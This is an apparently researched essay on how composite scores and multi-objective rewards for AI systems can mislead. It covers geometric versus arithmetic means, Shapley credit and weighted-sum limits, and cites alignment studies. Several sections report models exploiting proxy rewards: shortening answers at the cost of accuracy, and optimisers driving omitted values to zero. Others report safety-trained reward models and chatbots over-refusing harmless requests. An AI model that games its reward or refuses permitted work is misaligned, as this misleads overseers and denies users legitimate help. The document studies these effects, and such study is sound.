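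Because the memory storage score is so low, improving it also raises the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

Fourati argues that the average over exponents is more realistic, partly because GPT-5's 24% is closer to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on another difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten domains are different quantities, and the figures would not have matched if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

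Fourati's main argument for the stricter exponents is that human abilities depend on one another, so the formula should treat them as complementary. Reasoning relies on working memory, for example, and people who do well in one domain tend to do well in the rest. But GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics with no long-term memory storage, so its abilities do not seem to depend on each other as a person's do. Where one ability does hold back another, the second ability's score is already lower, so a multiplicative formula penalises the same weakness twice.

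The argument works better for tasks that need several abilities. If a task needs two abilities, and each independently works 60% of the time, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. Averaging separate tests of the two abilities would give 60%.

Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 under the arithmetic mean but loses by 39.7 to 42.3 under the geometric mean. The reversal comes mainly from a test of understanding computer screens, on which Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. Small differences between low scores also have a large effect. Claude's lead of 1.6 to 1.0 on a set of very hard contest problems affects the geometric means more than GPT-5.1's lead of 61.6 to 47.1 on a test with long documents.

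A strict formula for combining the ten domains can't penalise a low score that has already been averaged with higher ones within a domain. GPT-5's score of 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, one of the ten domains, is a weighted average of five skills, including 100% for deduction and 0% for adapting to changed circumstances. A weighted geometric mean of the same five skills, with the same floor, is 19%.

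### When is it right to multiply?

The opposite error is to add the scores when each dimension is worthless without the others. An equally weighted arithmetic mean gives a policy scoring (1, 1, 0) a composite of 0.67 and a policy scoring (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) a composite of 0.60. If the true value is the product of the scores, the first policy is worth 0 and the second about 0.22, so the mean ranks them in the wrong order.

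Multiplication is clearly right for a chain of steps that must all succeed. An aid payment helps a family only if the software identifies the family, an official approves the case and the money arrives. Welfare, harm avoidance and fairness depend on one another less strictly. An unfair programme that feeds half the hungry families in a district is worse than a fair one, but few people would say it is no better than one that feeds nobody.

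GTAlign applies a product to conversations between a person and a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to estimate how each possible kind of reply, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question, would affect the user and the model, and then to choose one that served both. The reward during training was

W = √(U · L)

where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. The model's "welfare" is not a claim about feelings. It is a score for the quality, length and reasoning format of the answer.

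Zhu and colleagues chose this formula because they wanted the score to meet three conditions:

- It treats the two sides alike.
- It rises whenever one side gains and the other does not lose.
- It is zero if either side's welfare is zero.

The condition about zeros rules out the arithmetic mean and every other power mean with a positive exponent. The geometric mean meets the condition, but so do the harmonic mean and all other power means with negative exponents. The condition also conflicts with the one about gains, because if the user's welfare is zero, the score has to stay at zero even when the model's welfare rises.

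In tests on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety, the model trained on the product scored higher on W than the one trained on an equally weighted sum. The largest gap was in mathematics, where the scores were 0.500 and 0.426. This comparison favors the product, because that model was trained to maximise W. But in the published figures it also had the higher plain average of U and L on all four tests, including 0.51 to 0.46 in mathematics, even though the other model was trained to maximise that average. This suggests that the product was a better training signal in this experiment, but not that it is a better measure of welfare.

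The product also protects less against wrong answers than it seems to, because U and L are themselves weighted sums. U falls to zero only if an answer fails on quality, length and reading time at once. Answer quality makes up half of U and 40% of L, so a wrong answer of the right length, with brief and correctly formatted reasoning, can still get 0.5 for U and 0.6 for L. This gives a W of 0.55, which is higher than the trained model's average in mathematics.

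Multiplying scores also works only if none of them can be negative. Zhu and colleagues' training instructions allow payoffs as low as −5 and tell the model to maximise the sum of the two payoffs, not their geometric mean. Two payoffs of −3 would have a product of 9, which would look like a good result for both sides.

### Which dimension deserves the credit?

Researchers often measure how much a component matters by removing it and seeing how far the result drops. This is misleading when components multiply. If any of the three steps in the aid payment fails completely, the family gets nothing, so each step appears to contribute 100% of the benefit, and the three contributions add up to 300%.

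*Shapley values*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, solve the adding-up problem. Imagine introducing the components one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one adds when it arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average addition:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components, S is a set of components already in place, and v is the value that a set produces. In a product of three components, the value is zero until the last one is added, so that one gets all the credit. Each component comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit overall.

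The result depends on what "removing" a component means. Suppose the three steps succeed 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, so 36% of payments get through. If removing a step means setting its success rate to zero, each step's Shapley value is still a third of the total, even though the last step is the weakest. To find out which step causes the most loss, the agency should compare each one with a perfect step. Taking logarithms turns the product of the success rates into a sum, and on that scale the steps account for 10%, 22% and 68% of the shortfall.

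Removing one component at a time can also understate importance. If two safeguards each catch every error, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. Shapley values give each safeguard half the credit, but they don't predict the effect of removing a component. An agency that removed one of the three payment steps because it had only a third of the credit would still lose the whole benefit.

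### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The clearest evidence of dependence comes from experiments that train otherwise identical models for different values. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, did this with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its training. They trained six small language models separately on human judgements of helpfulness, of harmlessness and of both. Three runs of each combination produced 54 reward models.

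The tests show a reward model two or more answers and check whether it gives the best one the highest score. These are four of the 25 tests, all with two answers, so guessing would give 50%:

| What the better answer does | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Answers a harmless request that looks harmful | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
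| Answers an everyday request well (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Follows the instruction, unlike a tempting rival (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

In the top two rows, training on one value left the other close to zero. This is a severe trade-off and an example of component collapse in practice. A plain average of those two rows hides it, giving 46% for the models trained on helpfulness, 51% for those trained on harmlessness and 53% for those trained on both. The geometric means are 4%, 23% and 52%, respectively.

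In the last row, harmlessness and helpfulness seem to complement each other, since training on harmlessness improved a form of helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that this training makes reward models less likely to favor answers that only seem helpful. But the models trained on harmlessness also preferred the worse answer to most everyday requests, and on many tests their results were nearly the reverse of those of the models trained on helpfulness. They may simply have given low scores to eager, polished answers, which is correct on a test where such answers only seem helpful. Training on both values did not preserve the improvement.

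Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the models. They identified the neurons most active on each kind of data and found that the two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained on both values lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one value lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

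They also copied the shared neurons' activity from each kind of single-value model into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tests, the two sources usually pushed accuracy in opposite directions, which supports the idea that the values compete for the same neurons. Helpfulness tests showed almost no pattern. Because they switched off one group at a time, a group may seem unimportant only because it had a backup, as with the two safeguards above.

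Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?*, report a similar trade-off between safety, values and cultural norms. Models trained only on safety data scored up to 97% on a measure of sensitivity to violations, but their false alarm rate rose above 50%, compared with 10% to 20% for the general-purpose versions. These measures are hard to interpret because, as defined, they depend on an automated judge's verdict on the model's own new answers, so a high "sensitivity" could also mean that the model answered badly.

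### Fairness to one group against fairness to another

Dependence also occurs within a single dimension. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to avoid gender bias and measured how this affected other kinds of bias, an effect known as *bias spillover*. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half the questions give enough information to identify the right person, and the rest give too little, so the right answer is "unknown".

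Across all questions, accuracy rose for every group in every model, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. By this measure, reducing gender bias complements other kinds of fairness. But the results for questions about physical appearance look different when the two kinds of question are separated:

| Model | Too little information | Enough information | All questions |
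|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

When the models should have said "unknown", they became more likely to pick someone based on appearance. Llama also got worse on such questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0). Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup reverses in the total. In this simpler case, a large gain on one kind of question outweighed a loss on the other, so the average hid the trade-off.

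The models may have become more likely to name a person whatever the question, which would raise one column and lower the other. This can't fully explain the results, because accuracy on questions about race improved in both columns for all three models. The falls for Mistral and Llama are large enough to take seriously, but Qwen's is only 19 of 788 questions, and the statistics published for Qwen contain at least one error, a p-value of 1.611, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

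### Measuring dependence between many values

With more than a few values, testing each pair takes a lot of work. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, propose a single measure of how much a system's values change together when someone tries to change one. They use ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, power, benevolence and tradition. Their dataset describes 264 everyday scenes from 12 countries and, for each scene, actions that express or suppress particular values. Four language models rated the actions before and after the researchers steered the models towards or away from a value, usually by adding examples to the prompt.

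Chen and Shen calculate two things. One is the average change in each of the other values, divided by the size of the change in the target value. The other, the tax itself, starts from the change in every value on every sample and takes the correlation between each pair of values, R_uw. The overall tax is

nVAT = √(Σ R_uw²) / √10

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different values.

Across the main prompting experiments, the tax ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Similar gains sometimes came with different taxes. For example, steering DeepSeek-V3.2 away from power gave a gain of 0.11 and a tax of 0.09, while doing the same with GPT-4o-mini gave a gain of 0.12 and a tax of 0.14. Chen and Shen conclude that evaluators who look only at the target value miss important side effects.

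Ten values form 90 ordered pairs, so by the formula the typical correlation is the tax divided by 3, or between 0.03 and 0.05. Correlations this weak would appear by chance in about 600 samples of completely unrelated values. The figures therefore suggest that most of the values moved almost independently, though a few pairs may be more strongly linked.

The tax squares the correlations, which removes their signs, so it cannot distinguish complements from trade-offs, although the underlying correlations included both positive and negative ones. Chen and Shen intend the tax to ignore sign, since they regard any unplanned movement as a loss of control. The tax also misses any side effect that is the same on every sample. If steering a model towards security lowered its benevolence by 0.2 each time, the drop would show up in the average change but not in the correlation.

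One of Chen and Shen's examples illustrates such a side effect. Volunteers are helping families at a crowded health fair. Before steering, the model's response was to guide families to the services and offer to watch their children. After steering away from power, it was to stand back and wait quietly while the families managed on their own. An evaluator who scored only the reduction in power would have recorded this change as a success. Chen and Shen picked the example because the change was large, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

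## What happens to each dimension when a system is trained on the combined score?

Training on a composite score applies its exchange rates repeatedly, to any policy the system can reach, whereas an evaluator who reports the score applies them only to a handful of existing policies. Under the aid agency's plain average, $50,000 a month in benefits offsets ten more wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 households. If the software can add $60,000 in benefits for every ten, each trade raises the average slightly, so training keeps pushing the system to make more of them. Starting from policy B in the first example, five trades would raise payments from $700,000 to $1 million, wrongful cut-offs from 20 to 70 per 1,000, and the average from 0.63 to 0.67.

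### Policies that a weighted sum cannot reach

On a chart with welfare on the horizontal axis and fairness on the vertical axis, each attainable policy is a point. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best policy by this score is the last point the line touches as it slides away from zero.

A rubber band stretched around all the points encloses their *convex hull*. Where the outer edge of the points has a dent, the band runs straight across it. Changing the weights tilts the sliding line, but at any tilt the line passes every policy in the dent before it reaches a policy at one end of that straight stretch, so a policy in the dent is never the last one it touches.

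For example, let P score 0.9 for welfare and 0.1 for fairness, Q score 0.1 and 0.9, and M score 0.45 on both. No policy dominates another, but the midpoint of P and Q is 0.5 on both dimensions, which is better than M. If S is any weighted sum with positive weights, then

S(M) < ½ S(P) + ½ S(Q) ≤ the larger of S(P) and S(Q)

so M always loses to P or Q. The same argument kept DeepSeek-V3.1 out of first place in the re-ranking of language models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain the limit with the supporting hyperplane theorem, which covers any number of dimensions. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, cite it as a reason not to train on a single reward where values conflict.

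M does win under a geometric mean, by 0.45 to 0.30, because the lines of equal score are curved and can touch the frontier where it dents inward. If M scored only 0.25 on both dimensions, its geometric mean would be 0.25, and it would lose here too.

Mixing policies can also produce average scores that no single policy reaches. If the agency ran P in half its districts and Q in the other half, and each score was an average across districts, it would get 0.5 on both. But every district would still have a very low score on one dimension.

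### When all the effort goes to one dimension

How effort turns into results determines whether the attainable policies form a dent. Suppose a share x of the effort goes into welfare and the rest into fairness. The table compares the case where the welfare and fairness scores are x² and (1 − x)² with the case where they are √x and √(1 − x).

| Effort on welfare | Squared returns: welfare, fairness | Sum | Square-root returns: welfare, fairness | Sum |
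|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1, 0 | **1** | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.563, 0.063 | 0.625 | 0.87, 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71, 0.71 | **1.41** |
| 0% | 0, 1 | **1** | 0, 1 | 1 |

With squared returns, doubling the effort on a dimension quadruples its score, so the equal-weight sum is highest when one dimension gets all the effort and the other gets none. Unequal weights do not change this. If welfare has weight w and gets a share x of the effort, the sum is wx² + (1 − w)(1 − x)². This curve bends upward everywhere, so its highest point is always at one end. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches all the effort from fairness to welfare.

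Gradual training would reach the same extremes. With equal weights, the slope of the sum is 4x − 2, which is zero at x = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. A system that starts at 0.51 drifts towards pure welfare, and one that starts at 0.49 drifts towards pure fairness. Two training runs with the same reward could therefore collapse different dimensions.

With square-root returns, each extra unit of effort adds less, so the balanced policy gets the highest combined score. Changing the weights also shifts effort gradually. If w is the weight on welfare, the best share of effort to put there is w² / (w² + (1 − w)²). A weight of 0.6 therefore puts 69% of the effort into welfare and gives scores of 0.83 for welfare and 0.55 for the other dimension.

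The collapse under squared returns is a mistake if the weights were only meant to compare policies that were already fairly balanced. But someone who would trade a point of fairness for a point of welfare at any level should prefer scores of 1 and 0 to scores of 0.25 and 0.25, so for them the collapse is the right result.

### Dimensions that the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different cause of collapse, in which the objective omits something people value. Their model makes these assumptions:

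- People care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those are in full use, raising one means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The system's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the system pursues it as far as it can.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes, and get a higher score.

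Their example is a feed that recommends content. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the feed starts at 1 each for revenue and engagement, the two rewarded attributes, and at 7 for each of the other two, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward the rewarded attributes, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two fall to zero. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop shifting resources.

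The loss in this example has a limit, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that losses can be as large as you like under two conditions. Roughly, increasing any attribute must eventually become impossible or not worth the resulting decrease in the others, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

A capped scale can omit part of a dimension in the same way. The agency's harm avoidance score reaches zero at 100 wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 households. If it cannot go negative, wrongful cut-offs beyond that point do not lower the system's composite score, even though that score includes harm avoidance.

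Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list everything that matters. The second is to let people keep revising the objective. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

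The second remedy works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designers to respond. They should reward the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the feed, those are revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, there is no reason to favor any pair, and the designers should stop. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state, provided people know at every step how much they value each attribute.

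The bleak result depends on the attributes competing. If better community well-being brought in more advertising revenue, rewarding revenue alone could improve both.

### Paying for some tasks and not others

Economists have studied this problem in employment. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function to writing a contract, because neither can fully capture what its author intends. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer chooses how much to pay for each measured result, and the employee then decides how to divide their effort.

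A two-task version shows why it matters whether the tasks are complements or substitutes. Suppose the agency pays caseworkers for each case they process but cannot measure how carefully they check it. Let a₁ and a₂ be the extra effort on speed and care, compared with what the caseworkers would do without a bonus. Their cost is

½(a₁² + a₂² + 2k·a₁a₂)

where k lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, the tasks are substitutes, because effort on one makes the other more tiring. If k is negative, they are complements. With a bonus of v for each unit of speed, the caseworkers choose

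a₁ = v / (1 − k²) and a₂ = −kv / (1 − k²)

With k = 0.5, a bonus of 1 raises effort on speed by 1.33 and lowers effort on care by 0.67. With k = −0.5, the same bonus raises effort on speed by 1.33 and effort on care by 0.67.

If a unit of speed is worth w₁ to the agency and a unit of care is worth w₂, the best bonus is

v = (w₁ − k·w₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Here σ² is the noise in the measure of speed and r is how much the caseworkers dislike risk. With no noise and both tasks worth 1, the best bonus for speed is 0.5 for the substitutes and 1.5 for the complements. If care is worth 2 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is zero, even though the agency values speed and can measure it perfectly.

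A weight in a training reward works somewhat like a worker's bonus, except that it influences how model capacity and training time are used rather than effort. The right weight on welfare therefore depends on how pursuing welfare affects the dimensions that nobody can measure.

### When the average rises and one dimension falls

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, 2024) ran an early study of what happens when the reward combines several measures. They trained GPT-2, already an old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether its reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking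 a question.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* reports that when a model was trained on either of two rewards alone, the quality of its replies first rose and then fell, although the reward kept rising. The paper calls the turning point the *proxy point*. The best pair of targets for the two rewards together differed from the two separate proxy points, which the paper attributes to correlation between the rewards. An evaluator therefore can't find the safe range for each component by testing it alone.

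Moskovitz and colleagues then aimed for these targets instead of maximising a fixed sum. In their most successful method, the weight on a reward rises while the reward is below its target and can turn negative once the reward is above it. This produced better replies than fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The study covered only two rewards and judged quality with other automatic measures of text instead of human ratings.

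In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how an average can hide a loss during training. They trained a version of Llama 3 on pairs of better and worse answers, then measured how often its answers were harmless and how often a judge preferred them for helpfulness.

| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
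|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Safety data only | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| Helpfulness data only | 30.0% | 68.3% | 49.2% |
| One after the other, best of 64 answers | 97.5% | 46.4% | 71.9% |
| Both together, best of 16 answers | 99.5% | 54.4% | 77.0% |

Training on safety data alone raised the average score by almost 15 points, while helpfulness fell by 14. Training on safety and helpfulness data together improved both scores, though helpfulness rose much less than harmlessness.

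Huang and colleagues trace the conflict to the prompts. When a prompt asks only for something dangerous, the safe answers are mostly unhelpful refusals, and generating more answers doesn't change that. They rewrote prompts to combine a dangerous request with a complementary one, so that a single answer could be both safe and useful. On the chart above, this adds better policies instead of changing the slope of the line.

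### Different results, same training signal

Even with sensible weights, a training algorithm can lose information when it adds up the rewards. A widely used method, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and adds up the rewards for each. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

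*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns both rewards, so training doesn't encourage earning both any more than earning one.

Their alternative, GDPO, standardises each reward separately before adding them, as the method in *MO-GRPO* does. Passing both tests then gives an advantage of 1.41, twice as much as passing one.

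GDPO does not recover every distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which two pass only the first test and one passes only the second. The two standardised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO's total is zero. This contradicts their argument that GDPO still provides a signal here while GRPO gives zero.

GDPO also changes the relative weight of each dimension from question to question. If 8 of 16 answers are short enough but only one is correct, correctness counts about twice as much as brevity. If 8 are correct, the two count equally. Nobody chose these weights, although giving extra weight to a rare success may be useful in training.

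In a test of software tool use, a small model trained with GDPO scored higher on both dimensions than one trained with GRPO, with 32.8% against 30.2% for accuracy and 80.7% against 76.3% for correct formatting. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation scored 29.3% for accuracy, almost as much as ordinary GRPO, but 0% for formatting.

Neither method removed the trade-off between accuracy and length in the mathematics tests. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The table shows the results for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The last column, added here for comparison, is the plain average of accuracy and the share of answers within the limit.

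| Training | Correct | Too long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4% | 85.6% | 35 |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 74 |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | **76** |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 62 |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | **57.7%** | 12.3% | 73 |

With separate rewards, the average more than doubled while accuracy fell. Shortening answers was the easier goal. In a smaller model's training curves, the length reward was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped.

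Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. A goal that is easy to meet can be worth pursuing even at a low weight.

It worked better to change the formula so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, which makes the two dimensions complements. With this change, GDPO produced the only model in the table that was more accurate than the original. Yet the plain average ranks this model below the two trained with separate rewards, both of which lost accuracy.

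### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues adjust the weights during training. Their main method calculates each objective's *gradient*, which is the change that objective would make to the model's parameters. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. They trained Qwen3-8B for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning, starting from equal weights. The weight on short answers soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which was harder to improve.

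They compared the method with three sets of fixed weights under each of three training algorithms. The table shows the best fixed-weight result for each dimension, so the results for different dimensions can come from different sets of weights.

| Algorithm | Accuracy: best fixed → adaptive | Tokens: best fixed → adaptive | Clarity: best fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% → 83.6% | 831 → 650 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
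| REINFORCE | 76.4% → 80.2% | 1,336 → 1,202 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| RLOO | 83.0% → 82.0% | 824 → 701 | 0.94 → 0.98 |

Adaptive weights made answers shorter and clearer each time, but under RLOO they lowered accuracy by a percentage point. Gains were also limited for two other models, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

Lu and colleagues present changing weights as a way to reach policies that fixed weights miss, but their rule does not guarantee this. It gives more weight to the objective with the larger gradient, on the assumption that the system still has much to learn there, which is true only when returns diminish. In the effort example with squared returns, suppose 60% of the effort goes into welfare. The gradients are 1.2 for welfare and −0.8 for fairness, so the rule increases the weight on welfare and speeds up the collapse. With square-root returns, it increases the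 weight on fairness and restores the balance.

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026) keeps the gradients for two rewards separate until the last step. If the gradients broadly agree, the method stops the larger one from dominating the smaller. If they conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other. When one goal has priority, it changes only the less important goal's gradient.

In one study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to be helpful and harmless scored an average of 5.59 for helpfulness, compared with 5.17 under the best rival method, and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 6.46. Most of the improvement came from balancing gradients that already agreed, and handling conflicts added only a little. The two goals were compatible through most of training, so helpfulness and harmlessness do not always compete. However, the test scores seem to come from the same reward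 models that guided training, so they may partly reflect the over-optimisation that Moskovitz and colleagues found.

On mathematics, the method raised average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points to 66.7% and shortened answers by 19%. GRPO, GDPO and a third method shortened them further but reduced accuracy to between 59% and 61%. The separate gradients may not explain all of this difference, because Fang and colleagues also gave credit for length only among correct answers, much like the conditional reward that helped GDPO.

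### How much should each test count?

Developers also respond to the scores that others publish. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model to this case. A benchmark designer chooses the weights on the test questions, and an AI lab decides where to invest in response. For a single question, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

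Here w is the social value of doing better on the question, x is how easily the lab can improve, s is the variance of the results, and r is how much the lab dislikes risk. With many questions, the formula becomes

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

The matrix M also records which questions improve together, and Σ contains the variances and covariances.

Without noise, the weights equal the social values, as long as the lab can improve each question independently. Improvability matters only because it determines how much noise reduces a weight. Suppose welfare and harm avoidance both have a social value of 1, x and r are also 1, and the noise variances are 0.25 for welfare and 3 for harm avoidance. The best weights are then 0.80 for welfare and 0.25 for harm avoidance, so the harm measure gets less than a third of the welfare measure's weight because it is noisier. Testing more cases would narrow the gap if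 the noise came from the test, but not if it came from differences between training runs.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the three ingredients separately for OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks:

- **Welfare:** They used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model matched each test question to work activities.
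- **Improvability:** They compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of three kinds of training, and estimated what each improvement would cost.
- **Variance:** They compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting conditions.

Only 6% of the weighted matches were with activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. For each of the 52 mathematics questions in one comparison, at least one general-knowledge question dominated it on the two welfare measures. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions. Initial training on large amounts of text was cheapest for only 14%, and those questions typically cost 29 times as much to improve, so equal weights would encourage labs to neglect them. HellaSwag, which asks models to choose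 the most plausible continuation of a text, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

The welfare results cover only what workers want from AI at work, and leave out consumers, scientific uses and safety. A low score for mathematics therefore doesn't mean society would gain little from better mathematical ability. Estimates of how easy it is to improve on individual questions are very uncertain. One HellaSwag question about dog tricks ranked 1,489th for ease of improvement among roughly 14,900 questions, but could plausibly rank anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd.

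The models in the study were also far smaller than the leading ones, and the cost and noise estimates came from different model families. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate final weights, which would have required choosing a value for the lab's dislike of risk and a single definition of welfare.

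## How often do composite scores mislead in practice?

Composite scores often don't mislead. If the dimensions rank policies in much the same order, any sensible set of weights gives nearly the same result. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a version of this in 1938, and psychologists used it in the 1970s while looking for better ways to predict how well people would perform.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared three ways of combining several measures into one prediction: human judgement, regression, which estimates the best weights from past cases, and an equally weighted sum of the standardised measures, with the sign reversed for any that fall as the outcome rises. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes. The regression figures come from applying the weights to people outside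 the sample used to estimate those weights.

| What they predicted | People, measures | Human judgement | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 861, 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | **0.46** |
| Students' first-year grades | 90, 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 111, 3 | 0.19 | **0.48** | 0.38 |

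Equal weights beat human judgement every time and regression in two cases out of three. Regression does badly on small samples because its weights partly fit the noise. Dawes put the minimum for regression at 15 or 20 people per measure. The psychiatric study had 78 people per measure, and the study of grades had nine.

Even an evaluator who knew the true weights would gain surprisingly little from them. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considers standardised, uncorrelated measures whose true weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose a forecaster uses 0.5 for all of them. An error of e in one weight costs e² of the variance explained, and the average of e² over that range is 1/48. With three measures, the forecaster loses about 6% of the variance. (Wainer's paper gives half this figure, because it integrates e² over the range without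 dividing by the range's length. The conclusion survives the correction.)

Wainer attached two conditions. Each measure has to point in the right direction, and the measures should correlate positively with one another.

### When the weights start to matter

A small calculation shows how much depends on the second condition. Take three standardised dimensions in which every pair has the same correlation, r. One evaluator weights them equally. Another uses 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so that one dimension counts three times as much as each of the others. The correlation between their composites is

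√[ (1 + 2r) / (3 × (0.44 + 0.56r)) ]

| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation between the two composites | Pairs of policies in a different order | Correlation of the equal-weight composite with each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 5% | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 16% | 0.58 |
| −0.4 | 0.56 | 31% | 0.26 |

The third column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. When the dimensions agree, the two evaluators put 95% of pairs in the same order despite using different weights. When the dimensions conflict, the evaluators disagree about the order of nearly a third of pairs, and the equal-weight composite is a weak predictor of any single dimension. Weights therefore matter most when the dimensions conflict, which is also when people are most likely to disagree about the weights.

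The 1970s findings are also of limited use to an AI evaluator because they concern prediction. Wainer limited his own conclusion to people who are "interested solely in prediction", and Dawes could check the predicted grades against the real ones. An aid agency that combines welfare, harm avoidance and fairness can't test its weights this way, because it has no later measurement of how good a policy really was. The success of equal weights at predicting grades is no reason to think that welfare and fairness matter equally.

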